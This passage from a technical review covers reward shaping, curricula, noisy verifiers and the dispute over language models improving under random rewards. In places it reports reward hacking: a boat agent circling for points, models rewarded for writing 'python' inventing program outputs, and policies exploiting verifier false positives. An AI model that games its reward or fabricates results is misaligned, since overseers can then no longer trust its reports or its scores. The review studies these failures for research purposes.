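This is good evidence against simple distance rewards but not against shaping in general. The shaped rewards replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward designed with enough knowledge of the task can make the task easy.

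Relabelling still depends on the agent reaching useful states. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so an agent with a very distant goal learns only from failures. In the lifting task, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. More recent methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelled attempts.

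### A teacher that looks for regret

Another kind of curriculum changes the environment itself. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a teacher that builds mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point. Their method, PAIRED, has two agents attempt each maze. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train, and the antagonist shows what is achievable. The teacher's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

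regret ≈ antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The teacher and the antagonist try to increase the difference between the antagonist's return and the protagonist's, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. An impossible maze gives the teacher no reward, because both agents fail. A teacher trained only to minimise the protagonist's return would be rewarded for walling off the goal.

Rewarding the teacher for regret can also favour mazes that are only slightly too hard. Suppose solving a maze gives a reward of 1 minus 0.01 per step, failing gives 0, and the protagonist fails both a 10-step maze and a 50-step maze. If the antagonist solves both, regret is 0.9 on the short maze and 0.5 on the long one, so the teacher is rewarded more for proposing the short one. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the teacher has to find a harder one.

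Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. On one, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents whose teacher minimised their return and 0 percent for agents trained on random mazes. On another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none. In theory, the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium, but training doesn't always reach one.

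### Choosing problems by difficulty

Language models trained with RLVR also face the corridor problem, since GRPO provides no learning signal on problems that the model never or always solves. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that practitioners routinely discard both kinds.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also tried discarding problems that were merely very easy or very hard. At each training step, the model writes 16 responses to each problem it is given. A problem enters the batch only if its pass rate, the share of responses the verifier accepts, falls within a chosen band. The method tries more problems until the batch is full.

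Their theory favours a pass rate p of 50 percent, where the reward variance, p(1 − p), is highest. They claim that the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This bound does not hold in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 12.5, but their exact formula gives a divergence of 4.3. With the same β, the exact divergence is higher for a harder problem, at 6.7 for p = 0.1.

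GRPO's advantage formula gives a better reason to prefer problems of intermediate difficulty. In a group of 16 responses, the average absolute advantage is 1 if the verifier accepts eight of them, but only 0.48 if it accepts one.

The filter did help in their experiments. These are Qwen2.5-3B's average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
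| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3% |
| 20–80% | 29.8% |
| 30–70% | 30.1% |
| 40–60% | 29.9% |
| Below 60% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% | 23.8% |

Removing only the easy problems or only the hard ones did worse than no filter. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since a single problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, one of the benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6 to 41.8 percent with the 30–70 percent band. The narrowest band needed the fewest updates to beat unfiltered training, but it discarded so many problems that training could take longer overall.

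The best band varies between tasks. *QUBRIC* (2026), which extends this kind of training to tasks without a single checkable answer, compared bands of 10–30, 20–50 and 40–60 percent. The middle band did best on two of three tests and the easiest band on the third. The hardest band left less than half as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the data again between the major stages of training, because problems that were hard become too easy.

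Pass rates from a few responses are also unreliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled 1,023 maths problems as hard or not hard for a small model. With 8 to 16 responses per problem, the overlap between the sets of hard problems from two labellings was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. They estimate that reaching an overlap of 0.9 would take 242 responses per problem.

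A pass rate of zero is a particularly weak reason to discard a problem, because a model that solves it 2 percent of the time will still fail all 16 attempts 72 percent of the time. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems that earlier researchers' rule excluded for earning no reward in training. The model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts at each. Some newer methods give the model the beginning of a correct solution to a hard problem, which is the language-model equivalent of starting near the goal.

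### When the reward is wrong

All these methods take the reward as given. With the CoastRunners score as the reward, a teacher like PAIRED's would search for courses on which the boat could collect more points, and would probably train an agent that can find a lagoon to circle for points on any course.

A curriculum can still help when a reward's flaws mainly make good behaviour hard to find. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) studied a robot that had to press a button without hitting the box around it. Their curriculum starts with a search for varied whole movements that score well, rather than with easier tasks. It then trains policies on a mixture of the best movements and new experience.

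In one experiment, the collision penalty was set far above its normal level, a common mistake in tuning robot rewards. Policies trained by an existing method, Domino, stopped interacting with the button and earned a return near zero. Policies trained with the curriculum also earned lower returns, but all of them still pressed the button.

The search helped because pressing the button scored better than staying away, even with the excessive penalty. Domino's policies didn't discover this because they incurred the penalty first. If the penalty had made every successful press score less than doing nothing, a better search would still have led to doing nothing. This single test therefore shows robustness to a badly chosen penalty weight, but not to a reward that ranks the wrong behaviour highest.

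A reward can also be correct but leave the goal ambiguous in most training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is almost always in the top left corner of a maze. A policy that always runs to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere, the corner-running policy still navigates skilfully but goes to the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

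If the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in 1,000, the corner policy loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so ordinary training may never correct it. But its regret in that maze is large, so a teacher that selects for high regret should choose such mazes more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes the policy can observe the whole maze.

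In the experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes learned to go to the corner unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With regret-based teachers, 1 percent was enough. The strongest teacher, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible return for each, worked even at one in 100,000. When it estimated the best return from past attempts instead, it did worse than random selection in a harder task with keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high return in the mazes that mattered.

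Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a correct reward in those rare mazes. If reaching the corner were rewarded there too, the corner policy would have no regret, and the teacher would not select those mazes on the basis of regret. Designers are most likely to make such mistakes in situations they didn't think about.

### How noise misleads the teacher

A teacher chooses tasks based on rewards, so errors in the reward also affect what the agent practises. With the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for a language model verifier, a problem that the model never solves has an observed pass rate of 34 percent. A filter that keeps problems with observed pass rates between 30 and 70 percent will keep it, along with every other problem whose true pass rate is below about 73 percent. If a fair coin toss determines the reward, every problem has an expected pass rate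 of 50 percent and so appears ideal for learning.

A wrong answer key can make a problem look hard. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong and the model rarely gives those wrong answers. If 10 percent of the correctly labelled problems are also ones it rarely solves, about a third of the problems that look hard have a wrong key. *QUBRIC* likewise found that items with very low pass rates were disproportionately noisy. At the other extreme, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* warns that once a model solves nearly everything, small verifier errors can dominate the remaining training signal.

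Discarding problems with a pass rate of zero removes wrong labels that the model never matches, but these did little harm. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes them from wrong labels that the model can produce, which stay in the data after this filtering and get reinforced. Zhu and Kang found that DAPO, which skips problems whose responses all score the same, was no more robust than ordinary GRPO.

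Some teachers instead measure learning progress and give more practice on tasks where the score has recently risen. If a teacher compares two sets of 16 attempts on each of 20 tasks, and each reward is a coin toss, the task with the largest apparent gain will seem to have improved by about 33 percentage points. The teacher will then assign more practice on that task, even though nothing has changed.

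Noise can also undo PAIRED's protection against impossible mazes. In practice, PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. Suppose each agent makes ten attempts and a faulty sensor has a 10 percent chance of recording a failure as a success. In an impossible maze, the antagonist gets at least one false success 65 percent of the time, while the protagonist averages 0.1, so the estimated regret averages 0.55. In a maze that the antagonist always solves and the protagonist solves half the time, the estimate averages 0.45. The teacher would therefore get a higher reward for the impossible maze.

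Comparing the two agents' averages would fix the problem in this example, since both would average 0.1 in the impossible maze. But Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best return gave the teacher a less noisy signal when the rewards were correct. With either method, a systematic reward error would still distort the comparison if only one agent had learned to exploit it.

### Phasing in reward terms

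Some methods combine a curriculum with shaping by changing the weights of reward terms during training. For instance, a designer might start with a small collision penalty so that a robot doesn't learn to avoid collisions by staying still, then raise the penalty once the robot can do the task.

Braun and colleagues' second stage does something similar automatically. It trains several policies to behave differently from one another, provided each earns a set share of the best return seen so far. That best return starts at zero and rises during training, so the policies have room to explore early and must meet a higher standard later. Performance fell when the researchers set the standard from the start to the best return found in the search. HEPO's changing weight on the task reward is another example.

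Fading out a shaping term leaves the right reward at the end but doesn't guarantee that the policy will recover from what it learned earlier. The boat that shuttled between two stretches of channel for a bonus of 1 point would get more reward by racing once the bonus fell below 0.84. But if it has stopped exploring and never crosses the finish line, it won't learn to race, and when the bonus reaches zero it has no reward left to learn from.

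### Where the design work goes

Curricula remove some tuning. Florensa and colleagues' limits of 10 and 90 percent are easier to choose than the weight of a distance term because they are success rates. In one of Dennis and colleagues' experiments, a teacher pushed on the joints of a one-legged robot while it learned to hop. A teacher that minimised the robot's return made the task impossible as soon as a hand-set limit on how hard it could push was fully relaxed, while PAIRED's teacher kept the task solvable without such a limit.

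Curricula shift much of the design work from the reward to other parts of training. Someone has to build a simulator that can start in any state, write a rule that scores any goal, or decide which features of an environment the teacher may change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' teacher could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original training data contained no suitable mazes, but only if it was allowed to move the cheese away from the corner. Braun and colleagues had to choose the features that define when two behaviours count as different. For language models, developers have to choose a band of pass rates and spend compute generating enough responses to measure them.

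A badly ordered curriculum usually does less harm than a badly chosen shaping bonus, because it mostly wastes practice, whereas the bonus can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. The exception is a curriculum that leaves out the situations in which the right goal and a wrong one lead to different behaviour, since the agent can then learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

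## How to test a claim that training is robust to bad rewards

Researchers usually support a claim of robustness by training with a faulty reward and showing that a test score still rises. But the score can rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. The best-studied example is a dispute over language models that got better at maths when trained with random rewards.

### Learning from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They changed the rule for issuing rewards from run to run and kept the other settings the same. The run with wrong labels also used fewer training problems, only those on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500 and gained this much in 300 steps:

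| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts only drift. Rewarding 0.1, 30 or 70 percent of responses at random, instead of half, also raised accuracy substantially, though at different speeds.

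Other model families gained little from coin-toss rewards, and some got worse. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, coin-toss rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, none of the faulty rewards added more than 4.5 points.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 comes from a low starting score. Putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin in the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 68.8 percent, 2 points below its score after training with coin-toss rewards. Other placeholder texts didn't always help, but an ordinary prompt from another research group raised the score to 63.2 percent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined this and similar claims, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

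### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training could strengthen. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 percent of its answers without code. After training with rewards decided by coin toss, it wrote code in up to 95.6 percent of answers.

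This explains only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised the score to about 59.5 percent, roughly 10 points above the start. Making the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python added 15 points. In another test, the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped, but training on wrong labels improved MATH-500 scores as much as before.

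They then asked how random rewards could strengthen a habit, and suggested that ratio clipping was responsible. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token (a word or part of a word), it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the response. If this ratio is outside a set range, in this case 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes any contribution from that token that would move the ratio further out.

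With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average. Clipping changes this outside the band:

- above 1.2, only downward pushes count, so the token's probability tends to fall
- below 0.8, only upward pushes count, so it tends to rise

A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches clipping's upper limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. This helps Qwen2.5-Math because its answers are usually right when it writes code. It wouldn't help the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, since that model gets 39.9 percent right with code and 61.5 percent without.

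To test whether clipping caused the gain, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. The gain disappeared when averaged over several runs. But when they switched clipping off directly, results varied widely, and some runs still reached high scores. The other two ways avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth and could have reduced the gain by itself. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. The 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation and adds that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect an improvement in capability.

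### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the MATH-500 result but suspected contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the text the model first learned from. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
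|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From these incomplete MATH-500 problems, the Qwen model also gave the correct answer 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama.

They then built a test that no model could have seen, called RandomCalculation. A program generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Models almost never match the long decimal answers exactly, so the correct reward gives credit for being close. If the model answers a and the true answer is b, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

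r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 of these problems and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers over right ones, quickly ruined performance.

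Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not from the model's strength in maths. However, their clean test, RandomCalculation, also removes most of the benefit of writing code. Code that the model can't run may help it organise a word problem, but it helps little with calculating long decimals. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, rewarding the word "python" led models to invent program outputs, and accuracy collapsed. So if Shao and colleagues are right that the gains come from writing code, we would also expect little gain on RandomCalculation.

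In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the network. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

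This is good evidence of a shortcut, but how they chose the questions for their internal tests assumes part of the conclusion. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question it had learned to solve. One of their two main examples of contamination was Minerva Math, where Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised text. The perplexity results also come from training on wrong labels, which carry some information, so they may not apply to coin-toss rewards.

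### Model strength and entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They repeated the coin-toss training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping had nearly the opposite effect. Runs without it often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand. They also prove that, with these settings, the training objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the change clipping makes to it.

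The larger part is random and averages out, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. The total effect of random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while that of a consistent push grows in direct proportion to the number. If clipping always pushed the same way, its effect would catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. Real clipping effects are less consistent and would take longer, but a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates. The training runs are therefore stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the proof is.

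The entropy of the policy's choices fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the improvement. When the researchers switched to harder training problems, the model's accuracy fluctuated without improving. Becoming more confident improves a model's accuracy only if the answers it already favours are mostly right.

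Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage to them. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are correct. With a perfect verifier, the rewards of the correct responses would exceed the group average by a total of:

c × (1 − c/G)

The researchers define damage as the part of this total lost to mislabelling. With a coin toss, the formula above gives the average damage. In a group of 16 responses, it is 4 if eight are correct, 3 if twelve are, and 1.75 if fourteen are.

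This can explain why training is steadier for a model that gets nearly everything right, but not why its accuracy rises. The damage is smaller only because such a model has less signal to lose. On average, the coin toss destroys the whole signal at every level of accuracy. The formula also gives the same damage for four correct responses as for twelve, so stronger models don't always suffer less damage.

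Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. That run had no clipping and crashed around step 150, but the model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen maths model, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't gain as much even though it may also be contaminated, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the effect. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result doesn't show that the effect can occur without contamination.

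### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence on that point. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, taken from different stages of its development, for 500 steps:

- Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped.
- At the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3.
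- Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

The model couldn't have memorised answers to these newly generated problems, though the mid-training text may have taught it how to handle similar ones. The effect was also unstable across twelve versions from mid-training. The average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

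Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure what a model can learn without being told which answers are right. To prove that these rewards don't indicate the right answers, they imagine two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Nothing in training depends on the key, so every response, reward and update is the same. The argument resembles Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds. If the designers had wanted wrong answers, the same training would have produced the same model, so improvement with random rewards isn't evidence that a method can work out what its designers want.

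In one experiment, researchers replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Every run stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent when they removed the instruction too. The model had no problems to practise on in the successful runs, so training probably changed how it used abilities it already had.

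A second experiment tested Chen and colleagues' account. Two versions of OLMo trained on the same stored responses and random rewards. The version from mid-training gained more on average, 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of responses and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn rewards can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both versions.

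Some of the most striking results come from single runs. In the comparison with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, so the proof doesn't cover a result selected this way.

Random updates might raise average accuracy in such a model because a run that starts at 13.5 percent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so a few runs with large gains can outweigh many with losses. This would work only if the model is already close to solving the problems, which fits the weak results from earlier versions.

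### Where the explanations conflict

The studies agree that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can score much higher on MATH-500 after training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues also accept the clipping argument, but they think clipping amplifies memorised answers rather than the habit of writing code that Shao and colleagues propose. Memorisation and the coding habit are hard to separate because some of the model's answers to incomplete problems contained Python code.

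The results on clipping conflict. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains with clipping and no average gain without it, while Chen and colleagues found that removing it often helped. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and note that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

Wu and colleagues' completion test is strong evidence that contamination inflates Qwen's results on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues used new problems to show that random rewards can help even when the model hasn't memorised the answers. Both findings can be true, and together they cast doubt only on the claim that contamination explains every gain from random rewards.

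### Controls for a robustness claim

Each of these possible causes calls for a control, and experiments on faulty verifiers suggest several more:

| Control | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random and inverted rewards | The model improved because it learned from the reward |
| A well-prompted untrained model | Learning the expected format is learning to reason |
| Several model families | One family's habits are a property of the method |
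| Problems the model can't have seen | Recalling an answer is solving a problem |
| A true reward tracked beside the training reward | The task is going well because the training reward is rising |
| Separate tests of random and systematic errors | A method that tolerates random errors also tolerates exploitable ones |
| Error rates measured on the policy's own outputs | A verifier that was accurate before training still is |
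| Enough runs, with interval estimates | A lucky run is typical, or a loss too small to detect is no loss |

Random rewards show how much improvement is possible with no information from the reward. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. Inverted rewards show whether the learner follows the reward's direction, as the Qwen model did when it collapsed on RandomCalculation. An offline agent that performs well with negated rewards must be getting its direction from the recorded data. The final version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using rewards like these as diagnostic controls.

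Testing several model families matters because a method that works on one often doesn't work on others. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One method uses the majority answer as the label, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

To avoid contamination, researchers can use problems written after the model's release or generate new ones. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and generated arithmetic covers a narrow skill. A completion test like Wu and colleagues' can help with older benchmarks, but passing it doesn't rule out that the model has seen a reworded version of the problem.

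The true reward needs to come from a source that training doesn't use. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, where the majority answer served as the label, reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Averages can also hide damage. In another study they cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or rose.

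Researchers need to test each type of error separately because a remedy for one can fail on another. Cai and colleagues' forward correction works on random errors, but it failed when Zhu and Kang tested it with labels based on the model's own mistakes. False positives and false negatives also need separate tests, since only false positives can reward a wrong answer.

Error rates measured on a fixed set of answers may not hold during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. Even if it had accepted every correct answer, its J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. They note that the evidence for such changes is weaker for verifiers with an answer key.

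Label accuracy can also differ greatly from reward accuracy. In one study of majority labels, only 37 percent of the labels were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label.

The number of runs matters most when results split into successes and failures. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with an average gain of 26.8 points, four of eight runs reached 59 percent or more, and the others ended near where they started. If half of all such runs succeed, there is a one in four chance that three runs will all succeed or all fail, which would be misleading. Even with these eight runs, a rough 95 percent interval for the average gain is about 2 to 52 points.

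Training is robust to bad rewards if they lower the score only slightly. To show this, the confidence interval for the drop in score has to exclude any drop large enough to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the interval may still include such a drop. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the true averages with good and faulty rewards are the same. Ruling out a drop of 2 points would then typically take almost 20 runs with each reward.

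### How much evidence there is

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, which covers work up to September 2026, shows that researchers rarely meet these standards. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some of the 44 also use other model families, but results that rest on Qwen2.5-Math and older benchmarks are open to the contamination objection. The models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge.

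The evidence is especially limited for the most damaging errors, exploitable false positives. Only seven of the studies test a defence against them during reinforcement learning, and each covers one task or a few models. No study has shown that one method can handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. For agents that carry out long tasks with tools, the survey found audits of the verifiers but no training studies.

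A verifier's accuracy before training is also a poor substitute for these tests. In one study in the survey, judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made a policy worse, while those with at least 92 percent accuracy improved it. But in another study, replacing a rule-based checker with a much more accurate verifier added only 0.8 points.

Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies, not their size, because the models and training budgets differ too much. They propose a reporting standard that includes most of the controls above, along with the verifier's exact version and settings. The settings matter because two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on almost half of a set of correct answers written in different ways.

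### What proofs and experiments can each show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. Moya and colleagues proved that no method can detect accepted errors from the training record, which they could not have shown by testing methods one at a time. Likewise, no number of coin-toss runs could establish that the reward carries no information about correctness, but Mao and colleagues show this in a few lines.

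A proof can't show that its assumptions hold or that the effect it describes is large enough to matter. In the clipping dispute, Shao and colleagues derived the direction of the bias, and Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on its size. Neither result shows whether accuracy will rise, because that depends on whether the model's existing tendencies are good. Only training runs can show that, and the results so far conflict.

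A single well-controlled counterexample can refute a general claim, as Mao and colleagues' new problems did for the claim that random rewards help only through contamination. Showing by experiment that a method is safe is much harder. Someone who tested only the harmless phrase "let me verify" from Egashira and colleagues' experiments might have called the training robust and missed the collapse with "reason step by".

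Proofs and experiments are most useful together when the experiment checks what the proof assumes. Rad and colleagues' result that a positive J leads to learning assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on what else the model wrote. Researchers can test this by comparing error rates across answer formats, lengths and common phrases, separately for right and wrong answers, and repeating the comparison as the policy changes. If wrong answers in one format pass much more often than other wrong answers, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the overall J is still high.
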